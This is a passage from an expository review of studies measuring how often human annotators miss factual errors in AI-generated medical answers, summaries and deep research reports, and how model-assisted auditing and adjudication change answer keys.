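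The freelancers found 35 unfaithful summaries and the experts found 43, with 24 in common, for a total of 54. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many there might be in all. The formula that software engineers use for undiscovered defects gives (36 × 44)/25 − 1, or about 62. The GPT-4-assisted group then raised the number found to 60, close to the estimate.

This estimate is probably too low, because people tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, which increases the overlap. It also counts summaries rather than errors. A summary is listed once someone finds one error in it, so missing a second error would not change any of these numbers.

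## Annotators of long answers compared with later adjudication

A chatbot's answer to an open question usually has no single source document to compare it with, so the checker has to decide what evidence to look for and when to stop looking. To measure what people miss under these conditions, Cecil and Freedman had people and a language model check the same answers to medical questions, then had new reviewers judge the suspected errors.

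### From questions to verdicts

The questions are about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and are the kind that a patient or parent might type. A language model proposed them and a researcher picked the realistic ones. GPT-4.1 wrote 140 of the 541 answers, using a prompt designed to insert a factual error. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 wrote the other 401, and any errors in those were unprompted.

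Each answer was split at its line breaks, giving 4,377 sections in total, or about eight per answer. Many were headings. The analysis covered only the 2,161 sections that everyone who read them agreed contained a claim. At least two people had read 1,741 of these.

The first-pass annotators were six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical professionals. They rated the whole answer for accuracy on a three-point scale, then went through it section by section. They marked factual errors and statements that conveyed the wrong degree of certainty, risk or urgency, and commented on each problem.

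GPT-5 then served as an LLM judge. It checked one section at a time, with the question and some of the surrounding text, and gave a short reason for each verdict. Its instructions described errors as "fairly rare" and required it to be very confident before reporting one. In their guidelines, annotators were also told to expect most sections to be accurate.

The 834 sections that went to adjudication came from four places:

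| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| Annotators disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 suspected an error | 389 |
| The prompt should have produced an error, but nobody flagged one | 35 |
| Annotators flagged an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Two groups recruited through the research platform Prolific each reviewed the whole pool. The 21 medical experts, all from Prolific's category for general practitioners, answered from what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers had to find a trustworthy web page and copy out the sentences that best supported their verdict. Most sections had one reviewer from each group. The experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

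### What the first annotators missed

Cecil and Freedman built two answer keys, one from each group's verdicts. Undisputed sections kept their original label. The table gives each annotator's score.

| | Recall, experts' key | Precision, experts' key | Recall, fact-checkers' key | Precision, fact-checkers' key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-pass annotators | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% | 35% | 75% |
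| Students | 22% | 89% | 23% | 80% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 80% | 11% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The annotators were usually right when they flagged something, but they flagged little. Even combined, their flags would have missed at least 282 of the 692 sections that the experts judged wrong, because at most 410 sections in the pool had a flag from any annotator. GPT-5 also missed errors that people caught. About a fifth of the sections in the pool were ones that it had passed but the experts judged wrong.

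One error the annotators missed is in an answer to a parent whose teenager has greasy stools. The answer lists Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as possible causes. GPT-5's comment was that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically does not cause greasy stools. The expert who adjudicated the section also passed the claim at first, but wrote "I was initially wrong" after reading the comment. The error about ulcerative colitis is easy to accept because the claim is correct for Crohn's disease, and the two are often mentioned together as inflammatory bowel diseases.

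Surprisingly, the medical professionals had the lowest recall. Cecil and Freedman suggest that this may be because the AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on their own knowledge. This explanation would fit the laboratory finding that people overlook errors about things they know, but the study was not designed to test it. The groups read different sections, which were not assigned at random, and the AI researchers read only about half as many as the professionals. The professionals may also have accepted sections with small mistakes, because the guidelines defined a correct section as one "sufficiently accurate to share with the patient or caregiver".

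### Why GPT-5 first looked useless

GPT-5's precision was only 2% when measured against the key built from the annotators' unanimous verdicts. That key covered 1,339 sections, six of them marked wrong, and GPT-5 flagged five of the six. It must therefore have flagged between 200 and 330 sections in total, nearly all of which counted as false alarms.

A key of this kind labels many errors as correct text when annotators' recall is low. Suppose that two annotators each find 20% of the errors, independently of each other, and raise no false alarms. Both will find 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors, and both will miss 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. They will disagree on the remaining 32%, which the key excludes. For every error that the key records as an error, it records 16 as correct text. Measured against this key, a detector that flagged every error and nothing else would have a precision of 1/17, or 6%. Requiring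 more annotators to agree makes the key worse. With three, the same detector's precision falls to 1/65, or 1.5%.

### Ratings of whole answers

Most people who read a chatbot's answer form an overall impression without going through it section by section. Cecil and Freedman compared the annotators' average accuracy rating of each answer with the share of its sections that turned out to be wrong. The correlation was −0.39, so answers rated more accurate tended to have a smaller share of wrong sections, but the ratings account for only about 15% (the correlation squared) of the variation in that share.

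Most answers with three or more sections that received the top rating from every annotator contained at least one wrong section, and several were wrong in more than half of their sections. When an answer had only one or two sections and every section was wrong, annotators most often rated it fully accurate.

The low recall explains some of this, since annotators can't mark an answer down for errors they haven't noticed. Annotators also agreed little on the ratings (an alpha of 0.16), which weakens any correlation. But the guidelines said that a single incorrect statement could make an answer inaccurate, so annotators were not meant to give the top rating to answers with small faults. A reader's impression that an answer is sound therefore seems to be poor evidence that every part of it is correct.

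### The same check on another dataset

Cecil and Freedman re-examined part of an existing dataset to see whether the problem was limited to their own annotators. For that dataset, *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), clinical specialists annotated 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Practicing clinicians wrote the 108 questions and five models answered each one, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which also uses the dataset.

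Cecil and Freedman had medical experts review 124 sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with the specialists' original labels, and the experts confirmed errors that each had missed. GPT-5 had flagged 65 sections that the specialists had left unmarked, and the experts upheld 51 of those flags (78%). In the other 59 sections, the specialists had marked an error that GPT-5 did not report, and the experts upheld 32 of these (54%).

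The upheld flags vary in importance. One answer contains the harmless error that patients usually have their feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, in which a needle goes through the abdomen to draw fluid from the womb. It also describes mild bleeding afterwards as normal, although patients should report vaginal bleeding to a clinician. The expert rated the claim about bleeding a major error.

The 78% is the precision of GPT-5's extra flags and does not measure the share of all errors that the specialists missed. They were also looking for errors that could harm a patient, a narrower task than the experts had. Cecil and Freedman therefore say that their result should not be read as an audit of MedExpert under its own definition.

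### How much the adjudicated keys can bear

GPT-5 helped build the pool, which inflates its recall but does not explain the gap between it and the annotators. The fresh runs that contributed nothing to the pool still found about three times as many errors as an individual annotator. Pooling does not understate the annotators' recall either, because they would also have missed any errors in the 1,300 or so sections with claims that nobody adjudicated.

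A more serious problem is that the adjudicators knew what they were supposed to find. In the survey, they read that some reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt, and then saw the comments. Experts who had seen no error or felt unable to judge then answered a question that began "Assuming the comments are correct".

The experts reported an error before this step in 65% of their judgements and at this step in another 20%. Discarding all the later verdicts would shrink the key by about a quarter. Even if the key kept every error the annotators had caught, their recall would rise only from 21% to about 27%. The fact-checkers, who also saw the comments but had to produce their own evidence, arrived at nearly the same recall.

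In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two language models check news summaries that people had already labelled. Two of the researchers, who could see the original labels and the models' reasons, then reviewed disputed cases. Where both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. The researchers acknowledge that the models' reasons may have influenced the reviewers.

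In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) hid both the original and the model labels from their reviewers and shuffled the cases. Across four datasets of short texts, the reviewers agreed with the models in just under half of the cases where the model and original labels differed. The models were older and the texts different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding the labels, but it suggests that the 78% for MedExpert and GPT-5's precision of 90% are optimistic. Even the blind reviewers, however, found that 6% to 21% of the original labels they sampled were wrong.

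The definition of an error also widened between the first pass and the adjudication. Adjudicators could report inaccuracies "too minor to matter", and the experts' instructions gave references to nonexistent publications as an example. Annotators did not have to check references. About a fifth of the sections that experts judged wrong had a comment about citations, and about a fifth had one about missing information, although many of these also had comments about something else.

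The wider definition of error can't account for most of the annotators' misses. Slightly more than half of the experts' error verdicts were for major errors, meaning ones that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. If only these counted, and every error the annotators caught was major, their recall would be about 40%. Their actual recall of major errors is probably lower, since some of the errors they caught must have been minor.

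Finally, the adjudicators often disagreed. Pairs of medical experts who reviewed the same section agreed on 92 of 114 sections (81%), and pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 137 of 203 (67%). One answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue. A fact-checker could not find this on major hospitals' websites and called it a fabrication, while a medical expert recognized it as a possible complication. Individual verdicts in either key are therefore uncertain. The annotators' precision depends noticeably on which key is used, but their recall is low with either.

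### Auditing the labels behind FActScore

In a 2024 paper, Wei and colleagues ran their automatic checker, SAFE, on 16,011 claims from the biographies that freelancers had labelled for FActScore. According to the technology news site The Decoder, SAFE and the freelancers gave the same label to 72% of the claims. Wei and colleagues then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76, the freelancers right in 19, and both wrong in five.

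The 19% applies only to disputed labels. If all the undisputed labels were correct, the freelancers would have labeled roughly 77% of the claims correctly (72% plus 19% of the other 28%).

In the VentureBeat article *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to calling the system "superhuman", suggesting that the word might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The freelancers were somewhat better qualified than that description implies. Min and colleagues chose people who listed fact-checking as their expertise, gave them a two-hour qualification test and paid them $15–25 an hour.

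A stronger objection is that the freelancers judged whether English Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE searched Google. If a claim is true but absent from Wikipedia, "not supported" is the correct label under the freelancers' instructions, but a reviewer with access to the whole web will count that label as a mistake.

If SAFE was right in 76% of the disputes, about 21% of the freelancers' labels were wrong. Yet when two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88–96% of the claims. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 67% of these yes-or-no labels. This suggests that most of the supposed mistakes had a cause the freelancers shared, such as their instructions or their source.

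Gaps in Wikipedia are probably only part of that cause. When Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three. One was that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. The rules on relevance may also matter. The freelancers marked many claims as irrelevant without checking them, including plainly true ones, such as a statement that a named television series is a TV show. SAFE also sets aside irrelevant claims, but its standard for relevance may differ.

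The freelancers made ordinary mistakes too. They consulted Wikipedia to assign their labels, so memory is an odd explanation for the errors, though The Decoder reports that Wei and colleagues blamed people's reliance on memory and subjective judgement. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that freelancers had marked as unsupported, they found three wrong labels, typically because the supporting fact was not on the person's own Wikipedia page. For instance, Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* is mentioned on the newspaper's page rather than his. Among the cases where two freelancers had disagreed, about a fifth were plain mistakes, and most of the rest were debatable.

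These examples are false alarms, in which a checker rejected a true claim. The published totals of 76 and 19 combine false alarms with missed errors, so the audit can't give a recall figure to compare with the 20% for the medical answers. It is still good evidence that human labels can be unreliable even when the labellers agree.

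## Experts checking research reports that contain planted errors

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) planted errors in deep research reports, whereas Cecil and Freedman had to build their answer key from errors that somebody had suspected. Deep research reports are long, cited reports that AI agents write after searching many sources. Experts who checked reports in their own specialties without help judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

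### Time and expertise

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) counted the pairs of claims and cited sources in reports from four commercial systems. Perplexity's short reports averaged 25 pairs, Gemini's 78, OpenAI's 109 and Qwen's 117. Many other statements carry no citation. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a report could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that a single difficult one could take hours to check because the evidence was scattered across technical papers.

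The pilot also showed that checkers need narrow expertise. A specialist in training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes on a report about models that look up documents, and vice versa. PhD students often knew the fine details better than professors did. Adding a second checker from a neighboring specialty helped little because that person tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement but not the accuracy of the labels.

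Experts spent more than 400 hours on the finished dataset of 944 claims from 20 reports, or about 25 minutes per claim over four rounds of checking. On the main test set, the first round took about two thirds of their time. If that share holds for the whole dataset, a first check took about 17 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a report with 200 claims would take more than 55 hours and cost about $1,700 at the experts' average pay of $30 an hour. The actual time and cost may be lower, because the sample favored important and doubtful claims.

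Few people can spend that long on one document. The peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) checked only some citations, such as those supporting a paper's main claims or those that interested them. One said, "I don't have time to review every reference paper".

### The hidden tests

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in their area. They wrote six research questions, three AI systems produced reports on them, and each expert chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers do not mention a time limit or give the number of experts, but the test set has 15 reports, which implies five people.

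The experts judged about 40 sentences per report. They labelled each one supported, inconclusive or contradictory and gave a reason, and they could search the literature first. One faulty detail was enough to fail a sentence. About a quarter of the sentences, 143 in all, were hidden tests. The researchers had altered 120 of these to make them wrong, and the other 23 were narrow claims that their citations clearly supported. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

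The researchers modeled the alterations on mistakes they had seen AI systems make, and grouped these mistakes by stage of research. Collection errors involve the sources, such as an invented reference or a finding credited to the wrong paper. Analysis errors are misreadings of the evidence, such as a changed number or a correlation treated as a cause. Generalization errors apply a finding too broadly. The table paraphrases one example of each.

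| Stage | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Guo et al. (2025) showed how mobile DNA spreads antibiotic resistance in soil, and Forsberg et al. (2012) described less mobile resistance genes | The two papers change places |
| Analysis | About one bacterial cell in 1,000 carries a resistance gene | About one in 300 does |
| Generalization | Grit was one factor in the listening scores of 245 language learners, along with motivation and age | Grit was the main factor, and motivation and age mattered little |

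None of the altered sentences sounds odd. Swapping Guo and Forsberg is much like swapping Noah and Moses, because both names are associated with the topic.

The reports' own errors could be just as subtle. One report said that positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment correlated with students' engagement at 0.798. The figure was real, but the study had not separated positive emotions from negative ones. Other natural errors are easier to expose. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a financial report says that a British investigation of Amazon closed in February 2024, but anyone who opens the government page it cites can see that the date given there is 3 November.

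### What 60.8% means

The experts were right on 87 of the 143 tests. They had three labels, but the tests had only two answers, supported or unsupported. When Huang and colleagues scored automated checkers, they counted both "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as unsupported. They probably did the same for the experts, in which case an expert who found no evidence about an altered claim and labeled it "inconclusive" was marked right without identifying the error.

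Someone who rejected every claim would have been right on 120 of the 143 hidden tests (84%), but on only about 40% of all the claims, the share that were unsupported in the final key. The tests were mixed with ordinary claims, most of which were supported, and nothing suggests that the experts knew how many tests were false, so a score below 84% does not make them worse than a useless checker. A fairer comparison is with someone who rejects 40% of the claims at random, who would score 0.40 × 0.84 + 0.60 × 0.16, or about 43%, on the hidden tests. The experts did clearly better, unless they rejected far more claims than they should have.

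The researchers do not report separate results for altered and genuine claims, but the totals imply that the experts caught between 64 (53%) and 87 (73%) of the 120 planted errors. The lower figure assumes that they accepted all 23 genuine claims, and the higher figure that they wrongly rejected all 23. Both are well above the roughly 20% that Cecil and Freedman's annotators found, but the experts had the advantages of specialist knowledge, a financial incentive and a short list of sentences to judge.

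Doubtful answers in the answer key explain little of the experts' low score. About a month after the last round, the experts saw how the researchers had made the tests and agreed with 99.3% of the answers. Agreeing with an answer is easier than finding it, but the answers in the examples are hard to dispute. The experts had also been highly confident in their first verdicts, like the students who missed contradictions in short texts while rating their understanding as good.

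### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a single round of expert labels was not reliable enough to grade AI checkers. They proposed a procedure called audit-then-score, in which the answer key can change:

1. Experts label the claims and write down their reasons. These labels form the first key.
2. A model checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict, with evidence and an explanation.
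3. An expert compares the two arguments and revises the key if the model's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the model against the revised key. A later model can then challenge that key in the same way.

The experts audited challenges to their own labels. The researchers warned them that both people and models had made mistakes, but did not tell them how good each model was. The first model was SmolAgents, an existing search agent running on GPT-4.1. The second and third were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, which reads the whole report, searches for documents and generates follow-up questions about each one.

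The counts below follow from the published percentages. The last column assumes that the experts judged every genuine claim correctly, so it gives the fewest planted errors they could have caught.

| Round | Tests judged correctly | Planted errors caught, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 87 (60.8%) | 64 of 120 (53%) |
| Auditing SmolAgents | 115 (80.4%) | 92 of 120 (77%) |
| Auditing DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 122 (85.3%) | 99 of 120 (83%) |
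| Auditing DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 (90.9%) | 107 of 120 (89%) |

Recall certainly rose in the first audit, because the lowest possible figure afterwards (77%) is above the highest possible before (73%). Part of the gain could still come from experts rejecting claims more readily, which raises the score when five in six of the tested claims are false. But that can't explain all of it, because to get 130 tests right, the experts must have accepted at least 10 of the 23 genuine claims.

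### Why the experts improved

The experts weighed the models' verdicts rather than simply deferring to them. In the first audit, there were 63 tests on which exactly one of the two, the expert or SmolAgents, had been right. SmolAgents was right on 40 of these, and the experts changed to the correct verdict on 32. The experts had been right on the other 23, and they switched to a wrong verdict on only four. Their audited verdicts were more accurate than both their own first attempts and those of SmolAgents, which would have scored 73% alone.

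Better evidence probably accounts for much of the improvement. A model could supply a paper the expert had not found or a detail the expert had overlooked. Huang and colleagues also had models audit one another, and the audited verdicts were more accurate than the reviewed model's first verdicts. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker model acted as auditor, so the researchers concluded that the available evidence, not skill in judging it, limited accuracy.

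The auditors also had an easier task. In Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the DeepFact team explains that experts working from scratch must find and interpret the evidence, while auditors can compare two concrete cases. This fits the laboratory finding that people readily see an error once someone points it out. But each model supplied its evidence and argument together, so the study cannot separate their effects. A useful comparison would give some experts only the evidence and others only the argument.

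Repeated exposure may also have helped. The experts returned to the same reports over several rounds and, as Huang and colleagues note, became more familiar with the material. No group of experts rechecked its labels without a model, so we don't know how much a second look alone would have helped. The models also grew stronger from round to round, so we can't tell how much of the later gain came from stronger models and how much from another round of work.

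The last improvement, from 85.3% to 90.9%, is unlikely to depend on one or two unusual reports. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 15 reports, the third audit still scored higher than the second. However, the resampling treats the reports as independent, although each expert checked three of them. With only about five experts, the result could still depend on who took part.

### Errors that no model raises

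Audit-then-score can correct a label only if a model disputes it. In the first audit, the expert and SmolAgents were both wrong on 16 of the tests, and the experts corrected none of them. Later models exposed some of the remaining mistakes, but 13 tests still had the wrong verdict after the final round. The researchers could count these only because they had planted the errors. If an expert and all three models accept an error that was not planted, the final key marks it as supported.

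The researchers' sampling of ordinary claims makes such errors harder to study. They used SmolAgents to look for doubtful claims and sampled those more heavily, then used the same agent as the first challenger. The sample therefore favors errors that a model can flag as doubtful.

People do catch some errors that models accept. One report described Natural Questions, a set of test questions, as "multi-hop", meaning that each question takes several steps to answer. DeepFact-Eval passed the sentence, but a human checker rejected it because most of the questions need only one step. There would have been no dispute to audit if the human had also passed it.

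*NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI news reporting, has the same limitation. Experienced fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an LLM judge had marked false. In 60% of cases, they found the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim, for example, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. The review did not cover claims that both the experts and the judge had accepted, so it would have missed any false ones among them.

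### Finding errors in a whole paper

The experts in DeepFact knew which sentences to judge. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight reviewers the harder task of finding the errors in an entire AI-written paper within an hour. The paper described models that predict the effects of protein mutations, and the researchers had planted errors in it that misrepresented the underlying code or research records. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full records and an "audit agent", an AI system that could search the records and answer questions about them.

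| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four reviewers without the agent found one planted error between them. The unmatched reports may include real errors that nobody planted.

The groups are too small for precise estimates, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the agent. Reviewers who had only the paper and the code could not check statements against the research logs, which may have contained some of the evidence. In a separate experiment, Queen and colleagues falsified 25 of 50 claims from a research project and asked GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model, to identify the false ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the project's records and 0.268 with only the report. A false result can be consistent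 with the rest of a paper, so careful reading alone may not reveal it.

### What other studies of research reports measure

Most other studies in which people assess deep research reports do not count missed errors. Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports for quality, redundancy and factuality, and used their average scores as the standard for an LLM judge. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level annotators rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. In *ReportLogic* (2026), 25 annotators compared pairs of reports and were paid about $28 per comparison. In any of these studies, a reader could give a sensible rating without noticing a wrong date.

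Some studies have people judge individual statements. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had two annotators label about 8,800 small units, including claims and planned actions, from 20 research runs. Their kappa was 0.83 before they discussed their disagreements. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of graduate students judge 50 report sentences against source material they were given, and agreement was high. Neither study planted errors to find out what both annotators had missed.

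Researchers sometimes clarify a statement before experts give their final judgment on it. Experts evaluating *Kosmos* (2025), an AI system that conducts scientific research, marked a sample of its statements as supported, refuted or unsure. If an expert was unsure because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the researchers clarified it or added information and asked again. This helps establish whether the underlying finding is right, but someone reading the original report has only the unclear version to check.

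## Why annotators disagree

When two people label the same sentence differently, the labels alone don't show why. Cecil and Freedman list three possible reasons for disagreement among their medical annotators: missed information, wrongly chosen labels, and differences of opinion. The reason matters because only some disagreements have a right answer. If one person overlooked an error, a second look should settle it, but if the text allows two readings, more checking won't help.

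### Four causes

The simplest cause is that one annotator overlooked the error. In *Real-World Summarization*, crowd workers checked short AI-written hotel blurbs against descriptions of the hotels. One test item paired a hotel in Dubai with a promise of "wonderful views across the Hudson River". That is unfaithful by any reasonable standard, so anyone who accepted it can't have compared the two texts properly. In less obvious cases, researchers can point out the error to the annotator, explain it, and ask again. An immediate change of mind suggests an oversight. But people also give in to persuasive wrong comments, so researchers should include some false alarms and count how often annotators accept them.

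People can also notice the same mistake and disagree about whether it counts. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes two collections of AI answers to Arabic questions, HalluScore and HalluTruthQA. Under HalluScore's rules, a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty is an error but not a hallucination, while under HalluTruthQA's, any factually incorrect claim makes the answer a hallucination. Annotators following the two sets of rules would label "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1950" differently, even if both knew the year was wrong. Asking them separately whether the statement is correct and whether the rules cover that kind of mistake would reveal this source of disagreement.

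Annotators sometimes disagree because the source is ambiguous. One short story describes what seems to be an alien abduction but mentions only "strange figure(s)", and an AI summary calls them aliens. Many readers accept this, while others object that the story never says so. To test whether the wording caused the disagreement, researchers can change "aliens" to "strange figures" and ask readers again.

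Finally, annotators may disagree because they rely on different evidence. One of the Arabic questions was about the year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the AI answered 1945. Qabbani did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. An annotator who looks up only the year will accept the answer, while one who has the full verified answer will reject it. If annotators record what they consulted, researchers can show each annotator the other's evidence and see whether they still disagree.

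### FaithBench and its disputed cases

For *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues introduced labels for mistakes that people dispute. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, checked 750 AI summaries, ten for each of 75 short source passages. The researchers favored passages whose summaries divided automatic detectors. Annotators marked any doubtful words and chose one of three labels:

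- Unwanted: the passage contradicts the words, or they are neither supported by the passage nor true.
- Benign: the words are clearly a hallucination, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports them, so a reader would accept or even welcome them.
- Questionable: the words are not clearly a hallucination, and people may classify them differently.

Each annotator's overall label for a summary was the worst label they gave to any part of it, or "consistent" if they marked nothing. Agreement between annotators depended on which labels the researchers included.

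| Labels compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign (merged), questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Some of the drop is inevitable, because an annotator who chooses "questionable" expects other people to see the case differently. The benign label also depends on what each annotator knows. If a summary adds a true date, someone who knows the date should call it benign, but someone who can't confirm it may call it unwanted. In an earlier pilot, some annotators didn't know the terminology of European sports, and some source passages contradicted themselves, so the researchers removed those cases.

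Bao and colleagues first had annotators work alone, and agreement was sometimes as low as zero. Agreement rose considerably after the annotators discussed their differences, though they were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. The researchers conclude that even experienced professionals can miss hallucinations. However, discussion can also settle disagreements about what counts as a hallucination, and some annotators may have deferred to more insistent colleagues. A record of why each annotator changed a label would show how much of the rise came from corrected oversights.

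The choice of definition also affects how AI models rank. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained at least one, and the model tied for third among ten. Counting all three labels raised the figure to 83% and moved the model down to seventh.

### Rewriting a claim instead of judging it

*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that some claims should not get a yes-or-no label. The title refers to the film *Inception*, which ends while a top is still spinning. If the top falls, the hero is awake. A summary that says the top is about to fall gives one interpretation of the ending, and a reader can reject that interpretation without being wrong.

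Researchers returned to the 96 story summaries from *STORYSUMM*, and two of them read the annotators' explanations and identified four types of ambiguity. The most common was wording that partly matches the story but allows other meanings. In other cases, the summary assumed a small detail, skipped a step in a chain of causes, or stated outright what the story only implied. This last type was the rarest, so most of the ambiguity came from careless summarizing rather than from the stories themselves. All three annotators agreed on 76% of the claims in 15 summaries by graduate students and on 73% of those in AI summaries, a difference that chance could easily explain.

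The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric has a language model rewrite each claim to remove anything ambiguous or unfaithful, or repeat it unchanged if there is no problem. A claim counts as ambiguous if the model changes it, and the number of changed words indicates how much was wrong. The model also explains its changes. To test the rewrites, the researchers showed three freelancers either the original or the rewritten claim within its summary, and later asked which version was better.

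| | Original claims | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators gave the same label | 36% | 57% |
| At least two judged the claim faithful | 20% | 89% |
| Annotators preferred this version | 23% | 77% |

The rewrites were clearly better, but the rise in agreement is weaker evidence about ambiguity than it seems. The model also corrected plain errors, so most of the new claims were acceptable, and people agree more often by chance when one label dominates. If the three annotators judged independently and no claim was clearer than another, the majorities in the table would produce unanimous verdicts on about 38% of the originals and 52% of the rewrites. Chance agreement could therefore account for more than half of the increase. The percentages also imply a small sample of 44 originals and 47 rewrites.

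Subbiah and colleagues tested the role of ambiguity more directly in another experiment, in which a language model wrote clear versions of ambiguous claims and ambiguous versions of clear ones. All three annotators agreed on 56% of the clear claims and 27% of the ambiguous ones, little more than the 25% expected if they had answered at random. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the disagreement about stories, but the researchers attribute many of the disagreements about clear claims to annotator error.

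### Judging a given claim or searching for errors

Annotators often agree well when researchers give them both the claim and the evidence. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two evaluators with master's degrees or equivalent experience judged 100 claims from deep research reports. They only had to decide whether the cited document clearly supported each claim, and their kappa was 0.80.

That figure is based on very few errors. The final labels included 82 supported claims and only five unsupported ones. (The other 13 were presumably claims whose sources the evaluators couldn't open.) If each evaluator had rejected five of the 87 claims, kappa would be 0.79 with four rejections in common and 0.58 with three.

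The Arabic answers in HalluScore provide stronger evidence. Two annotators compared 14,059 answers from 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. The researchers had selected questions that tend to make models hallucinate, so the high agreement doesn't depend on a handful of errors. But even with verified answers, people agree less on finer distinctions. For HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type.

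Annotators in the hotel study had a harder task. They had the full description of each hotel, but they had to find the errors in the blurb, mark the exact words and classify each error as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Phrases such as "a local gem" did not count as errors, so annotators could disagree about how much praise a description justified. Two of the 124 crowd workers marked each of the 496 blurbs, and the researchers compared their marks. The table gives F1, which would be 1 if every mark had a match.

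| | Marks overlap and have the same type | Marks overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Longer descriptions | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Shorter descriptions | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Some pairs of workers marked the same words but assigned them different error types, which lowered scores on the stricter measure. Even on the looser measure, about two thirds of the marks had no match.

Many workers did poor work. Only 24% passed the two attention checks, although the researchers had run three pilot studies, screened the workers and offered a bonus that raised pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. The other 76% did not necessarily overlook an obvious error, because marking too much was a common fault. In-house experts then reviewed 60 marks, 20 of each type, and found no error in 32 of them. Of the 28 real errors, they thought only two were likely to bring demands for compensation or seriously damage the company's reputation.

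False flags were more common on longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the description flagged it as an error, although the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Yet the workers' flags overlapped slightly more on longer descriptions than on shorter ones, possibly because two workers who fail to find the same detail will both flag it. The researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine longer sources with potentially subjective judgements.

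These studies differ in too many ways to show that the task alone explains the difference in agreement. Han and colleagues used qualified evaluators, and an F1 score isn't directly comparable with kappa. But low-quality annotators can't fully explain the difference either, because FaithBench's specialists also had to find errors themselves, and their initial agreement was sometimes zero.

Annotators can disagree even when they have both the claim and the source. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) showed crowd workers one summary sentence at a time and highlighted related sentences in the source, but alpha was only 0.28. The workers still had to interpret the highlighted passages, which may not have settled whether the summary sentence was accurate. HalluScore's annotators, by contrast, already had the verified answer.

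### Agreement without accuracy

Annotators can agree because they have all seen the same opinion. When Lee and colleagues also showed workers a language model's verdict on each sentence, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.28 to 0.55, and adding the model's reasons raised it to 0.63. The workers still rejected 19% of the errors the model reported and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it marked as correct. But a shared suggestion will make people's answers more similar whether it is right or wrong, so the rise in alpha doesn't show that their labels became more accurate.

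People can also agree because they overlook the same errors, as the freelancers who checked the story summaries sentence by sentence did despite their high kappa. A majority vote makes this problem worse when errors are hard to find. Suppose that three annotators each find a share p of the errors, independently of one another. The share that at least two of them find is

p²(3 − 2p).

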